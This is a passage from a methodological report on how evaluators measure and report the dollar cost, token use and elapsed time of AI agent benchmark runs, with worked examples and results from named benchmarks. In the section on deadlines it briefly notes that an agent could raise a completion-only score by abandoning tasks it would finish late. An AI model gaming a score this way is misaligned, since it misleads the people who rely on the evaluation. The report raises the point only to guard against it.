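That result is probably too harsh. One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, using only abstracts and code repositories for two papers that failed to load, MLE-bench and OSWorld. The full MLE-bench paper does report usage. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* quotes its figures of 1,800 GPU hours for one run through 75 machine-learning competitions, and 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview. That deserves full marks under the audit's rule. Kapoor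 and colleagues had also noted a rough cost estimate in OSWorld's repository. With both corrections, six of the eight papers would still score zero.

The audit covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, and a benchmark's later users may disclose more. McFadyen and colleagues' check of 61 papers, announcements and leaderboards is better evidence about those users. It found a stated cost limit in only four.

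Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, so they would rather change the software than ask reviewers to be stricter. They supply patches of about 30 lines each that make two open-source agents save a record at the end of every run. The record has fields for tokens, tool calls, elapsed time, dollar cost and the source of the prices. A leaderboard could start accepting these records alongside scores without waiting for AI companies to agree.

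If token counts aren't reported, outsiders need an execution trace to count the tokens themselves, and often they can't get one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

A few organisations build cost into their rules. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks of abstract puzzles, lists cost beside score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best result in the 2025 competition was 24% at $0.20 per task. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, competition entries could use $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task. The leaderboard flags provisional costs that ARC Prize estimated from another model's prices, and it shows only systems that cost less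 than $10,000 to run. That limit keeps the list practical but excludes the runs that would show what a very large budget can achieve. ARC Prize's community leaderboard also lists costs, but most of its results are self-reported.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fixes the budget in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. A model may try each problem only once, and it can spend at most $300 and work for no more than 72 hours on that try (Epoch AI, 2026). The most impressive AI results on open problems had come from inside AI companies, and Epoch AI notes that these companies had disclosed little about how they obtained them. Epoch AI publishes its budget, code and harness.

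GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 3% on this benchmark, or two problems. Readers know that this score cost at most $300 a problem, or $20,400 for the full set, but they can't tell from it how Astra would do with $3,000 a problem.

### A shared record of results

The evaluators in these examples each report cost in a different form, which makes their results hard to combine. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format and a public database, which held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. For each task, a record can include counts of input, output, total, cached and reasoning tokens, as well as the model's response time. Converters fill in token counts and response times from the logs of two evaluation frameworks, Inspect and Stanford's HELM.

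The team made the usage fields optional to include older results that a strict standard would have excluded. Many records therefore lack detail. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include even the maximum number of tokens the model could write. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that readers can't easily derive dollar costs from the format and leave this for future work.

The database is already useful where the sources published costs. It includes these results from CocoaBench, a benchmark for agents that perform digital tasks. The last column divides the mean cost by the success rate.

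| Harness | Model | Score | Mean time | Mean cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 45.1% | 378 s | $0.7 | $1.6 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 45.1% | 502 s | $1.0 | $2.2 |
| Cocoa Agent | GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 597 s | $2.3 | $6.3 |
| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.0% | 694 s | $2.0 | $5.9 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.5% | 674 s | $1.5 | $5.9 |

Codex and OpenClaw, both running GPT-5.4, would appear tied on a conventional leaderboard, although Codex was about 25% faster and 30% cheaper. Cocoa Agent, running the same model, cost over three times as much as Codex and solved fewer tasks.

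A harness that improves one model's score can lower another's. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code for a total of $87, and 42.2% in the CORE-Agent harness for $169. The older Opus 4.1 scored higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, 51.1% against 42.2%, though CORE-Agent again cost more. A published cost therefore applies to a model and harness together, and can't be worked out from the model's price list alone.

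In the CocoaBench records, dividing a system's total cost by its mean cost should give the number of tasks, but it gives about 166 for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and about 130 for Claude Code. Rounding can't account for a gap that large. All five scores fit a benchmark of 153 tasks, so some of the means probably cover a different set of runs. If Claude Code's total of $194.50 covers all 153 tasks, its cost per success is about $5.0 instead of $5.9. The same calculation for OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives $5.8, so Claude Code would be cheaper instead of tied with it.

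## How is the dollar cost of a task measured?

Readers can't check published costs, such as those in the CocoaBench records, unless they know which expenses the evaluator counted. Providers charge different prices for different kinds of token, and an attempt may also use paid tools, rented hardware and a human reviewer's time.

### The bill for one attempt

Each turn an agent takes is a separate call to the model. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation every time. Suppose an agent takes 40 turns, each adding 5,000 tokens of context, and writes 1,000 tokens per turn. The first call has 5,000 input tokens, the second 10,000 and the last 200,000. Input across all 40 calls totals 4.1 million tokens, about 20 times the length of the final conversation. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input costs $20.50 and the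 output $1.00, or $21.50 in total.

Providers reduce this cost with caching. They store text that the model has already processed and charge much less when a later call reuses it. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026), in *TraceBench*, a test of agents that diagnose changes in simulated mechanical systems, calculate cost as follows:

cost = (fresh input × p_in + cached input × p_cached + output × p_out) / 1,000,000

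Each p is a price per million tokens. The price list for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the two prices used above and a price of $0.50 for cached input. With caching, the full input price applies only once to each new token.

| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 200,000 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Cached input | 3,900,000 | $0.50 | $1.95 |
| Output | 40,000 | $25.00 | $1.00 |
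| Total | 4,140,000 | | $3.95 |

This calculation leaves out the fee some providers charge to store text in the cache. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records, lists October 2026 prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. For both models, storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than ordinary input. That surcharge would raise the cost of the example from $3.95 to $4.20. If a slow tool let the cache expire after turn 20, the harness would have to store 100,000 tokens again, which would add about $0.58 more.

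Caching can affect the cost of a task more than list prices do. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was half the price of Opus 5.5 for fresh input, cached input and output, but in the same benchmark an average attempt cost $2.45 with Argon and $1.56 with Opus. Argon used about 910,000 input tokens per attempt at the full price, while nearly all of Opus's input went through the cache.

Reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working towards its answer, usually cost the same as other output tokens. The 1,000 output tokens per turn in the example include them. If the model wrote another 4,000 reasoning tokens per turn, the output would cost $5 instead of $1, and the whole attempt would cost $7.95.

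Tools can add charges too, especially when they call other models. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of post-production work, could count some calls to image and speech models only when the harness recorded them.

A report that gives only the token bill leaves out the hardware that research agents need for their experiments. Revising one research paper with the *AppliedScientist* (2026) system took about nine hours on one graphics processor and cost $65, mostly for model calls. In *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), each attempt occupies an Nvidia H100 processor for two hours, so its 180 attempts took 360 processor-hours.

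### The model's cost and the evaluator's cost

Some of the money spent on an evaluation pays for the test itself. A reasonable rule is to count an expense as the model's cost if someone using the same system for real work would also have to pay it.

| Expense | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The agent's tokens, including those of any helper models | Model's cost |
| Paid tools and hardware for experiments | Model's cost |
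| Simulated users and other parts of the test environment | Evaluator's cost |
| Grading | Evaluator's cost |
| Writing and checking the tasks | Evaluator's cost, shared by every model tested |
| Human review and rework in real use | A separate cost to the user |

The cost of a task should include calls to helper models, which are easy to overlook, because a method that saves tokens in one model by using them in another may save nothing overall. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), which proposes a way to shorten an agent's context, counts the calls that do the shortening as well as the agent's own. The model's cost should also include a checker inside the agent but not an outside grader, as in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that consult stronger models, leaves out the cost of a simulated customer because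 it is part of the benchmark.

Including grading in the cost of running a model can make models look closer in cost than they are. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems shared by several colleagues leak private information. The main set of runs cost $1,549, a quarter of which was for grading. With grading included, GPT-6 Astra cost $547, nearly eight times as much as Kimi-K2.5 at $72. Grading cost roughly $42 to $54 for each model, so without it Astra cost at least 16 times as much as Kimi-K2.5.

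Creating the tasks can cost far more than running them. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, required at least $500,000 of experts' time to review tasks. The estimate assumes ordinary wages and uses a review time taken from a different activity, and its confidence rating is low to medium. It does not measure the cost of using a model.

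### Cost per success

The cost of an attempt doesn't show how many attempts a user will need. Cost per success takes this into account by dividing the mean cost of an attempt, c, by the success rate, p:

cost per success = c / p

If the agent in the example succeeds 40% of the time, each success costs $3.95 / 0.4, or about $9.90. An agent that costs only $1.50 per attempt but succeeds 10% of the time would cost more per success, at $15.

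The formula works because a user who keeps trying needs an average of 1/p attempts to succeed. This assumes that each retry has the same chance of success, which METR's mixed results for GPT-5 make doubtful. Suppose the 40% average comes from an equal mix of easy tasks, which the agent solves 70% of the time, and hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. An easy task then costs an average of $5.64 to solve, and a hard one $39.50. A user who needs every task solved pays about $22.60 per task, more than twice the $9.90 calculated from the overall average. If there are some tasks the agent never solves, the user can't get every task solved by retrying.

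Total spending divided by total successes is what the evaluator paid per success, but it isn't the price at which a user could buy a solution to any particular task.

Like pass@10, the formula assumes that someone can tell which attempts succeeded, and it leaves out the cost of checking. Benchmark scoring can also be wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that the agent had completed the task in 10.7% of them. At that error rate, an agent with a recorded success rate of 40% would really succeed about 46% of the time, and the example's cost per success would fall from $9.90 to about $8.50. The researchers didn't look for failures recorded as successes, and correcting those would raise the cost.

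### Paying people to review and redo the work

For most professional work, checking an answer takes time that somebody has to pay for. *GDPval* (2025) includes this in its measure of speed and cost. The measure describes an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it and does the whole job personally if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R is the review time, and H is the expert's time to do the whole job. The win rate w is how often graders prefer the model's work to a human expert's. The dollar version uses costs instead of times. GDPval also has a version in which the expert tries the model several times before taking over.

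*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a critique of how researchers measure the time AI saves, calculates the savings for GPT-5. An expert takes 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and graders prefer its work 39% of the time. The model alone is about 90 times as fast as the expert. With review and rework included, the expected time is about 360 minutes, so the expert is only 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it.

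That result depends heavily on the assumption that the expert must start again whenever the model's draft isn't the better one. A slightly weaker draft might need only ten minutes of corrections, so *Counting the Bandages* treats 1.12 as the lower end of a range. At the upper end, where no draft needs fixing, the expert is 3.56 times as fast. Even a perfect model couldn't do better in this workflow, because review alone takes 27% of the time the job would take without AI. GDPval also assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft, so it leaves out the cost of errors they miss.

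Human review can cost so much that the model's own bill hardly matters. At $100 an hour, a 109-minute review costs $182. If the example's agent needed such a review after every attempt, its cost per success would be ($3.95 + $182) / 0.4, or about $464. An agent that cost $50 per attempt and succeeded half the time would cost about the same per success, so ten more percentage points of success would justify paying over 12 times as much for the model. When checking is nearly free, as with many software tests, the more expensive agent would be a bad choice, because it would cost $100 per success instead of $9.90.

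Review cost varies with users' wages, so a benchmark can't provide one figure that fits everyone. It can report the model's cost and success rate separately, along with any review times it measured, so that users can calculate the review cost from their own wages.

### Errors in the token count

Some programs include cached tokens in the input total and others list them separately, so an evaluator who combines the figures carelessly can charge for the same tokens twice. In the 40-turn example, charging the full input price for all 4.1 million tokens and then adding a second charge for the cached tokens gives $23.45 instead of $3.95.

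*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the costs of 333 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from their token counts, using a single price list. The median ratio of published to recalculated cost was 1.00, so most published costs were about right. But in two runs with Anthropic models, cached tokens had apparently been counted twice, and the published costs were about 10 and 12 times too high. The recalculation lowered one of these costs from $1,789.67 to $180.13.

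*Harness or Model?* (2026), which compares harnesses for coding agents, reports similar mistakes in its own cost accounting. Its original cost estimates were between 1.14 and 7.7 times too high, depending on the set-up. An earlier version of the paper also reported that cached tokens made up a steady 48% of the total in some set-ups. It had counted cached tokens twice in the total, which would make a true share of about 92% appear as 48%.

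Even correct token totals can be hard to compare, because cached tokens are counted in different ways. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make code run faster, describes three conventions in use. The first counts every token on every call, the second counts cached tokens at a tenth of their number, and the third ignores cached tokens. For the 40-turn attempt, these give totals of 4.14 million, 630,000 and 240,000 tokens, respectively.

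Providers may also charge for reasoning tokens that they don't show. *NatureBench* (2026), which asks coding agents to match results from published scientific papers, had incomplete output token counts for some models. It estimated them from the text the agents wrote, at about four characters per token. This method misses hidden reasoning, which may be most of the output. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, reasoning made up about 70% of Argon's output tokens, but only about $0.24 of its $2.45 cost per attempt.

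### Which price applies?

Most studies multiply token counts by list prices, which are the prices that providers advertise. A list price may differ from what a customer pays and from what the provider spends on chips and electricity. Outsiders rarely know the provider's costs. *AgenticVBench* lists several reasons why its invoices could differ from its estimates, including price tiers, regional charges, credits and retries that the harness doesn't detect.

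The Holistic Agent Leaderboard calculated the costs of 16 runs with OpenAI's o3 at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* used later prices of $2 and $8, which made the same runs five times cheaper. The original costs weren't mistakes, but a reader who compared them with newer results would think o3 was much more expensive than it had become.

When several companies host the same model, the evaluator has to choose a price. *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse biological images, priced DeepSeek V4 Pro at the rate of whichever company its routing service had chosen. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) priced OpenAI's open models at the rates of one host, Groq, and priced a model called MiroThinker at the rate of its base model. These choices are sensible, but another evaluator could choose differently and report a different cost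 for identical runs.

### Long runs, missing records and caps

A few long attempts can dominate an average, because the cost of rereading the conversation grows faster than the number of turns. With caching but no storage fee, the 40-turn attempt costs $3.95. The same agent would cost $11.90 for 80 turns and $39.80 for 160. If nine attempts took 40 turns and one took 160, the mean would be $7.54 but the median still $3.95. The median describes a typical attempt, but calculating a budget or a cost per success requires the mean, because it includes the cost of the long attempt.

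A spending cap lowers the mean cost but may also reduce the number of successes. Suppose four of those ten attempts succeed, including the long one. The ten cost $75.35 in total, or about $18.80 per success. With a $10 cap, the long attempt would fail and the total would drop to $45.55, or about $15.20 for each of the three remaining successes. The lower figure applies only to users who also stop at $10, and the cap reduces the success rate from 40% to 30%. A report that gives a cost per success should therefore also give the cap and the success rate.

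Caps aren't always exact. Liu and colleagues tested a system that checks some limits only after an agent returns its work, so the agent can exceed them. They rightly include the excess in their totals.

Software crashes can make a model look cheaper than it is if usage data is lost. *AgenticVBench* recorded zero tokens for attempts whose usage it couldn't recover, although the provider may have charged for them. It flags those attempts so readers know the zeros represent missing data.

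### Price lists, usage records and invoices

Recent papers have tried three main ways to make costs easier to check. The simplest is to apply one dated price list to every run. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro's peak prices on 23 September 2026, which were $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and later price changes won't affect comparisons between their results.

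This method gives no discount for cached input, so it can greatly overstate the cost. For one system, ARK, it gives an average of $69.31 per task for 48.85 million input tokens and 1.2 million output tokens. If 90% of that input had come from a cache at a tenth of the price, the cost would have been about $17. Omitting the discount could also distort comparisons between systems that reuse different shares of their context.

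Releasing the usage record for every call solves this problem. Gupta and colleagues did so, which lets others apply new prices or separate the cost of grading from the cost of the model. Such records can also show what a provider's labels mean. *Ask Your Advisor* recalculated the cost of 106,662 calls and matched the logged charges only by adding reasoning tokens to the output count. In *PiSAs* and *TreasuryQA Bench*, the output count already includes them. Applying the wrong convention would count the cost of reasoning twice or leave it out.

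Usage records can still be incomplete, and an invoice is the best way to find out. *BIABench* used billing data for some set-ups because the harness split each run into several sessions and its own count missed some of the tokens. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a proposal for accounting within companies, measures the gap as a share of the bill:

V = (amount billed − sum of estimated costs) / amount billed

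If a provider bills $1,000 and the estimates add up to $900, V is 10%. The proposal then divides the gap among changed prices, charges that fall in a different billing period, idle capacity and unrecorded usage. Invoices are also limited because they show what one customer paid and may combine several runs. When *Harness or Model?* compared its records with its account balances, some spending remained unexplained, and it could give only a range for the cost ratio between two harnesses.

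These methods work best together. An evaluator can release usage records, calculate costs from a dated price list and report how far the total is from the invoice. If the records are incomplete, it also helps to label the source of each cost. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) bases its spending total on 5,493 runs, of which 5,123 have cost logs written at the time. It separately lists the other 370, whose costs it took or reconstructed from other files.

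### A minimum record

For others to recompute the cost of an attempt, the evaluator needs to record the following for every model call:

- the exact model, the company hosting it and the date;
- the numbers of fresh input, cache-read, cache-write, output and reasoning tokens, with a note on whether the output count includes reasoning;
- whether the call served the agent, the test environment or the grader.

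For the attempt as a whole, the record should give:

- the result, the spending cap and the reason the attempt ended;
- any charges for tools, and the type and hours of hardware used;
- any time that people spent on review or rework;
- any missing usage data;
- the price list and its date, including discounts and surcharges.

A reader could use this record to recalculate the cost of the 40-turn attempt at the October 2026 prices for Claude Opus 5.5. Including cache storage, the attempt would cost $2.58 instead of $4.20.

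## How is elapsed time measured?

The 40-turn attempt from the previous section, in which the agent writes 1,000 tokens per turn, also shows what takes up the time. The speeds and delays here are invented.

| Part of the attempt | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the provider to start answering | 40 turns × 2 s | 80 s |
| Generating tokens | 40,000 tokens at 50 per second | 800 s |
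| Running tools | 40 turns × 5 s | 200 s |
| Rate limits and retries | 2 pauses × 60 s | 120 s |
| Total | | 1,200 s (20 minutes) |

The wait before an answer starts includes network delay, any queue for the provider's servers and the time the model takes to process the conversation. Generation time depends on how much the model writes and how fast the provider's hardware produces it. Tools are whatever the harness runs for the agent, such as a test suite or a database search. A rate limit is a provider's cap on how many requests or tokens a customer can use per minute, and a harness that reaches it has to pause and try again.

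The total time alone doesn't show whether the model was wordy or the server was slow. The attempt would take 73 minutes if the model wrote another 4,000 reasoning tokens per turn, or if it wrote no more than before but the provider's speed fell to 10 tokens per second.

The harness can separate waiting, generation and tool use by recording when it sends each request, when the first and last tokens arrive, and when each tool starts and finishes. It can separate waiting from generation only if the provider sends the answer as the model writes it. When several tools run at the same time, their individual times add up to more than the elapsed time.

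### Where the clock starts and stops

An evaluator can start timing when a user submits a request, when the application calls the model, or when the provider starts processing the call. Each later start leaves out some of the user's wait, so tairc's *Reporting Cost, Latency, and Failure Together*, an untested proposal for reporting standards, recommends stating which one the evaluator used.

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for timing computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent and the desktop run in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) on the same cloud service. The clock starts when the agent receives its instruction and stops when the agent finishes or reaches a limit. The measured time excludes preparing the desktop, starting the agent, waiting for a free machine and verifying the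 result.

The desktop's sandbox records how long it takes to carry out actions and return screenshots. Aggarwal and colleagues subtract this time from the total and call the remainder agent time. Agent time therefore combines waiting for the provider, generating tokens and any delays in the harness, so the published split can't show whether a slow agent had a slow provider.

These boundaries work well for comparing agents, but a user may wait longer than the measured time. A minute of preparation matters much more for a 90-second task than for a three-hour one. As with cost, evaluators can include whatever someone using the system for real work would also have to wait for. They can log preparation and checking times separately for readers who need them.

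### What the standardised timings show

Aggarwal and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting on OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. To save time, they used 50 of 295 eligible tasks, chosen so that the pattern of scores resembled that of the full set. The table gives some of the results. Scores include partial credit, and times and costs are averages over all 50 tasks, including failed ones.

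| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Mean time | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 74 s | $0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 89.6% | 101 s | $0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 |

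Kimi K3 matched Astra's score at the high setting but took 4.4 times as long. Gemini 3.8 Flash took the same time as Astra at its highest setting and cost less than a sixth as much. Smaller differences in score or time are less meaningful, because a single task is worth two points and times vary between runs. In five repeated runs at the low setting, Astra's average ranged from 86 to 92 seconds, so the four-second gap between Astra and Opus 5 is too small to rank them by speed.

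A lower reasoning setting doesn't always save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at its low setting and 268 at medium, though it wrote more than twice as many tokens at medium. At the low setting, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations. The low setting cost more than twice as much as medium and scored 33.6%, compared with 57.6% at medium.

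Speeding up the desktop also had an unexpected effect. Standard software for these tests takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, mostly because of a fixed two-second pause. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that responds within 28 milliseconds and ran Astra five times on each.

| Mean time per task | Standard desktop | Fast desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 75.7 s | 93.9 s |
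| Waits the agent asked for | 1.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Other desktop time | 12.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Total | 89.5 s | 99.0 s |

The fast desktop often returned a screenshot before the application had changed. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot without the window and asked for another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. The extra steps cancelled out the time saved and raised the cost from $0.53 to $0.91 per task. An evaluator therefore can't predict the effect of faster tools by subtracting the time saved from the old total, because the agent may behave differently.

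The study also allows a rough comparison with people. On the original 369 OSWorld tasks, people took a median of 112 seconds and Astra took a mean of 90. On the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the median human time was about 1.6 hours, according to Dong and colleagues. Astra averaged about 15 minutes on 52 of these tasks at the high setting and scored 75%. These figures compare medians with means on different selections of tasks, but they suggest that Astra's speed advantage is much larger on long tasks than on short ones.

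### Why times from different platforms rarely compare

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) tested models on routine office work with files, spreadsheets and databases. One large Qwen3 model averaged 72 seconds per task on a server with Intel's Gaudi 3 chips and 87 seconds on servers with AMD's MI300X chips. Its accuracy was almost the same on both, at 88.4% and 88.2%.

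This doesn't show that the Intel chips are faster. Roig hadn't tuned either platform for speed, and the version of the model-serving software varied. The timings also include the agent's work with files, and the Intel server read files from several drives working together, while the AMD servers used one drive each. Roig calls the times "informational only" and says readers should compare them only within a platform.

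Even that comparison needs care, because a compressed version of the same Qwen3 model took 119 seconds on the AMD chips instead of 87. Roig suspects the slowdown came from a setting that was needed to run the compressed version.

The machine that runs an agent's tools can affect the score as well as the time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that configuring this infrastructure differently can change coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between leading models. According to ZenML's summary of that work, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, and scores with the most and the least resources differed by six points. Raising resources to as much as three times the specified amount mainly prevented spurious failures,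 while larger amounts helped agents solve problems that they otherwise couldn't.

When a model runs on a provider's servers, evaluators can't standardise the hardware that generates its tokens. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore also estimated how long each agent would take if every model wrote 100 tokens per second. Astra at its low setting would then take about 30 seconds per task instead of 90. The estimate is too low because it leaves out the time the model needs to read the conversation, but it shows how much of a measured time can depend on the service. Opus 5 falls behind Astra in this estimate because it writes more tokens.

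The adjusted figure helps researchers compare how efficiently agents work, but a user needs the measured time, which can change whenever the provider changes its service. That time may also depend on what the user pays. If a provider offered twice the generation speed at twice the token price, the 40-turn attempt would take 800 seconds instead of 1,200. The user would pay double to save a third of the time, because faster generation doesn't shorten the tool runs or the other delays.

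### Parallel attempts

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task in a one-hour attempt. If eight attempts run at the same time and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)^8 ≈ 0.94

When eight one-hour attempts run in parallel, the user waits one hour and pays for all eight. Running up to eight attempts in sequence, and stopping at the first success, gives the same 94% chance of success. This takes about 3.1 attempts and 3.1 hours on average, and at most eight hours. Running them in parallel saves about two hours on average but uses nearly five more attempts.

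Attempts on the same task can be far from independent, as they were for GPT-5 in METR's tests. Astra at its low setting fully completed an average of 87.2% of the 50 OSWorld tasks per run, and 88.0% at least once in five runs. If every attempt at every task had an independent 87.2% chance of success, the share completed at least once would exceed 99.9%. Astra completed 42 of the tasks every time and six of them never, so four more parallel attempts per task would have raised the completion rate by less than one percentage point.

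Finding the successful attempt can also take longer than the attempts did. A test suite might check eight programs in a minute, but a person who needs ten minutes to review each of eight reports could spend 80 minutes reviewing after waiting an hour for the reports.

An evaluation that runs tests in parallel also has two quite different time totals. Roig's tests used about 3,500 hours of running time, or 147 days, but finished in under two weeks because many ran at once. Evaluators can use the longer total to plan hardware and the shorter one to know when results will be ready. Neither total is the time for one task. Attempts that run at once can also slow each other down if they share a server or a rate limit.

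### Timeouts as hidden budgets

A timeout ends an attempt after a fixed time, so it also limits how many tokens the model can write:

maximum tokens written = generation speed × (time limit − time spent on everything else)

If the 40-turn example had a 30-minute limit, waiting, tools and rate limits would take up 400 seconds and leave 1,400 for generating tokens. That is enough for 70,000 tokens at 50 per second, but only 28,000 at 20 per second. The same model could therefore pass a 40,000-token task on the faster service and fail it on the slower one, and a reader who saw only the lower score could not tell that speed was the cause.

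On a few OSWorld 2.0 tasks that each model could complete at every setting, Astra generated 15 to 21 tokens per second of agent time and Gemini 3.8 Flash generated 42 to 48. A time limit would not necessarily favour Gemini, however, because it generated more tokens than Astra and took longer on the benchmark as a whole.

One way to avoid this problem is to set the limit well above the time agents normally need. Aggarwal and colleagues allowed 11 hours per task on OSWorld, where the slowest agent averaged about 12.5 minutes. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, the Terminal-Bench team first ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose new time, processor and memory limits that didn't affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or attempts that exceed the output token limit.

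Generous time limits make an evaluation slower and more expensive, since a stuck agent can keep running for hours. An evaluator who can't use them should report the limit and the number of attempts that reached it. Most of the publications that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no time limit, so readers often can't tell whether slow service lowered a score.

Timeouts also distort average times. Suppose seven of ten attempts finish in 10 minutes and a timeout stops the other three after an hour. The mean is 10 minutes if the evaluator leaves out the three stopped attempts and 25 minutes if the evaluator counts them as an hour each. Even 25 minutes underestimates how long the work takes, because the three unfinished attempts would have run longer. The median is 10 minutes whether or not the evaluator includes them.

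Quick failures, such as an agent giving up early or a server immediately returning an error, also lower the mean time without helping the user. In the OSWorld table, GPT-5.6 Luna was the fastest of all 56 combinations but scored almost 30 points below the best. tairc recommends reporting the times of successful and failed attempts separately and including every attempt in the total count.

### Tasks with a deadline

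Some tasks are only worth completing by a certain time. An evaluator can measure this with a success-versus-deadline curve, which is a score curve with elapsed time on the horizontal axis:

success by deadline d = attempts that succeed within time d / all attempts

Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks within ten minutes and 90% within an hour, while agent B solves 65% within ten minutes and 70% within an hour. Agent B is better when a customer is waiting on the phone, but agent A is better for a report due this afternoon. A single success rate and a mean time would not show this difference.

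An evaluator can get the whole curve from attempts run with a generous time limit, as long as the harness records when each one succeeded. As with other budgets, though, an agent that knows its deadline may work differently. The evaluator also has to divide by all attempts, because if the score counts only completed ones, an agent can raise it by abandoning tasks it is likely to finish late.

Dong and colleagues propose another measure for controls that disappear, such as a link with a countdown. Suppose the control stays usable for R rounds, in each of which the agent sees the screen and can act. If the agent takes the correct action in round r, its critical-window slack is:

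slack = (R − r + 1) / R

With five rounds, the slack is 1 for acting in the first round, 0.8 for the second and 0.2 for the last. Missing the window gives a slack of 0.

The benchmark counts rounds, not seconds, so faster hardware doesn't change the result. But an agent that thinks for a minute in each round gets the same slack as one that thinks for a second, even though a real countdown might have expired. Dong and colleagues therefore pair slack with success-versus-deadline curves and the share of attempts that miss a real deadline, measured on stated hardware. They haven't tested these measures on agents.

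### What to report

For readers to interpret a set of timings, the evaluator should give:

- the events that start and stop the clock, and anything left out between them;
- the median and upper percentiles of elapsed time, for successful and failed attempts separately;
- the time spent waiting for the provider, generating tokens, running tools and recovering from rate limits or errors;
- the time limit and the number of attempts that reached it;
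- the hardware for the tools and, if known, for the model, or else the provider and service tier;
- the date and location of the runs;
- the number of attempts running at once, and the number of parallel attempts or helper agents used for each result.

Upper percentiles show how long the slow attempts take, which a median does not show. The 90th percentile, for example, is the time within which 90% of attempts finish. Estimating upper percentiles takes a fair number of attempts. With 50 attempts, the 90th percentile depends on the five slowest, and the 99th is essentially the time of the slowest one. A report on a small benchmark can list every time instead, which also lets readers draw the success-versus-deadline curve themselves.

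## How can a curve of score against spending become one number?

An evaluator who logs the score, cost and time of each attempt can draw a score curve, but most readers want a single number they can quote and rank. In a July 2026 note, Tom Cunningham of METR compared the ways to get one. Each suits some curves better than others, and two of them can rank the same two agents in opposite order.

The measures are easiest to compare on an invented task. Suppose the job is to improve a program, and the score counts points of improvement, with no upper limit. For x dollars, the agent and the human score:

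s_A(x) = 0.2 × √x

s_H(x) = 0.005 × x

The human gains one point for every $200. The agent starts much faster, but doubling its score takes four times the money.

| Spending | Agent's score | Human's score | What a human would spend to match the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 0.5 | $400 |
| $400 | 4 | 2 | $800 |
| $1,600 | 8 | 8 | $1,600 |
| $6,400 | 16 | 32 | $3,200 |

### Measures that use only the agent's curve

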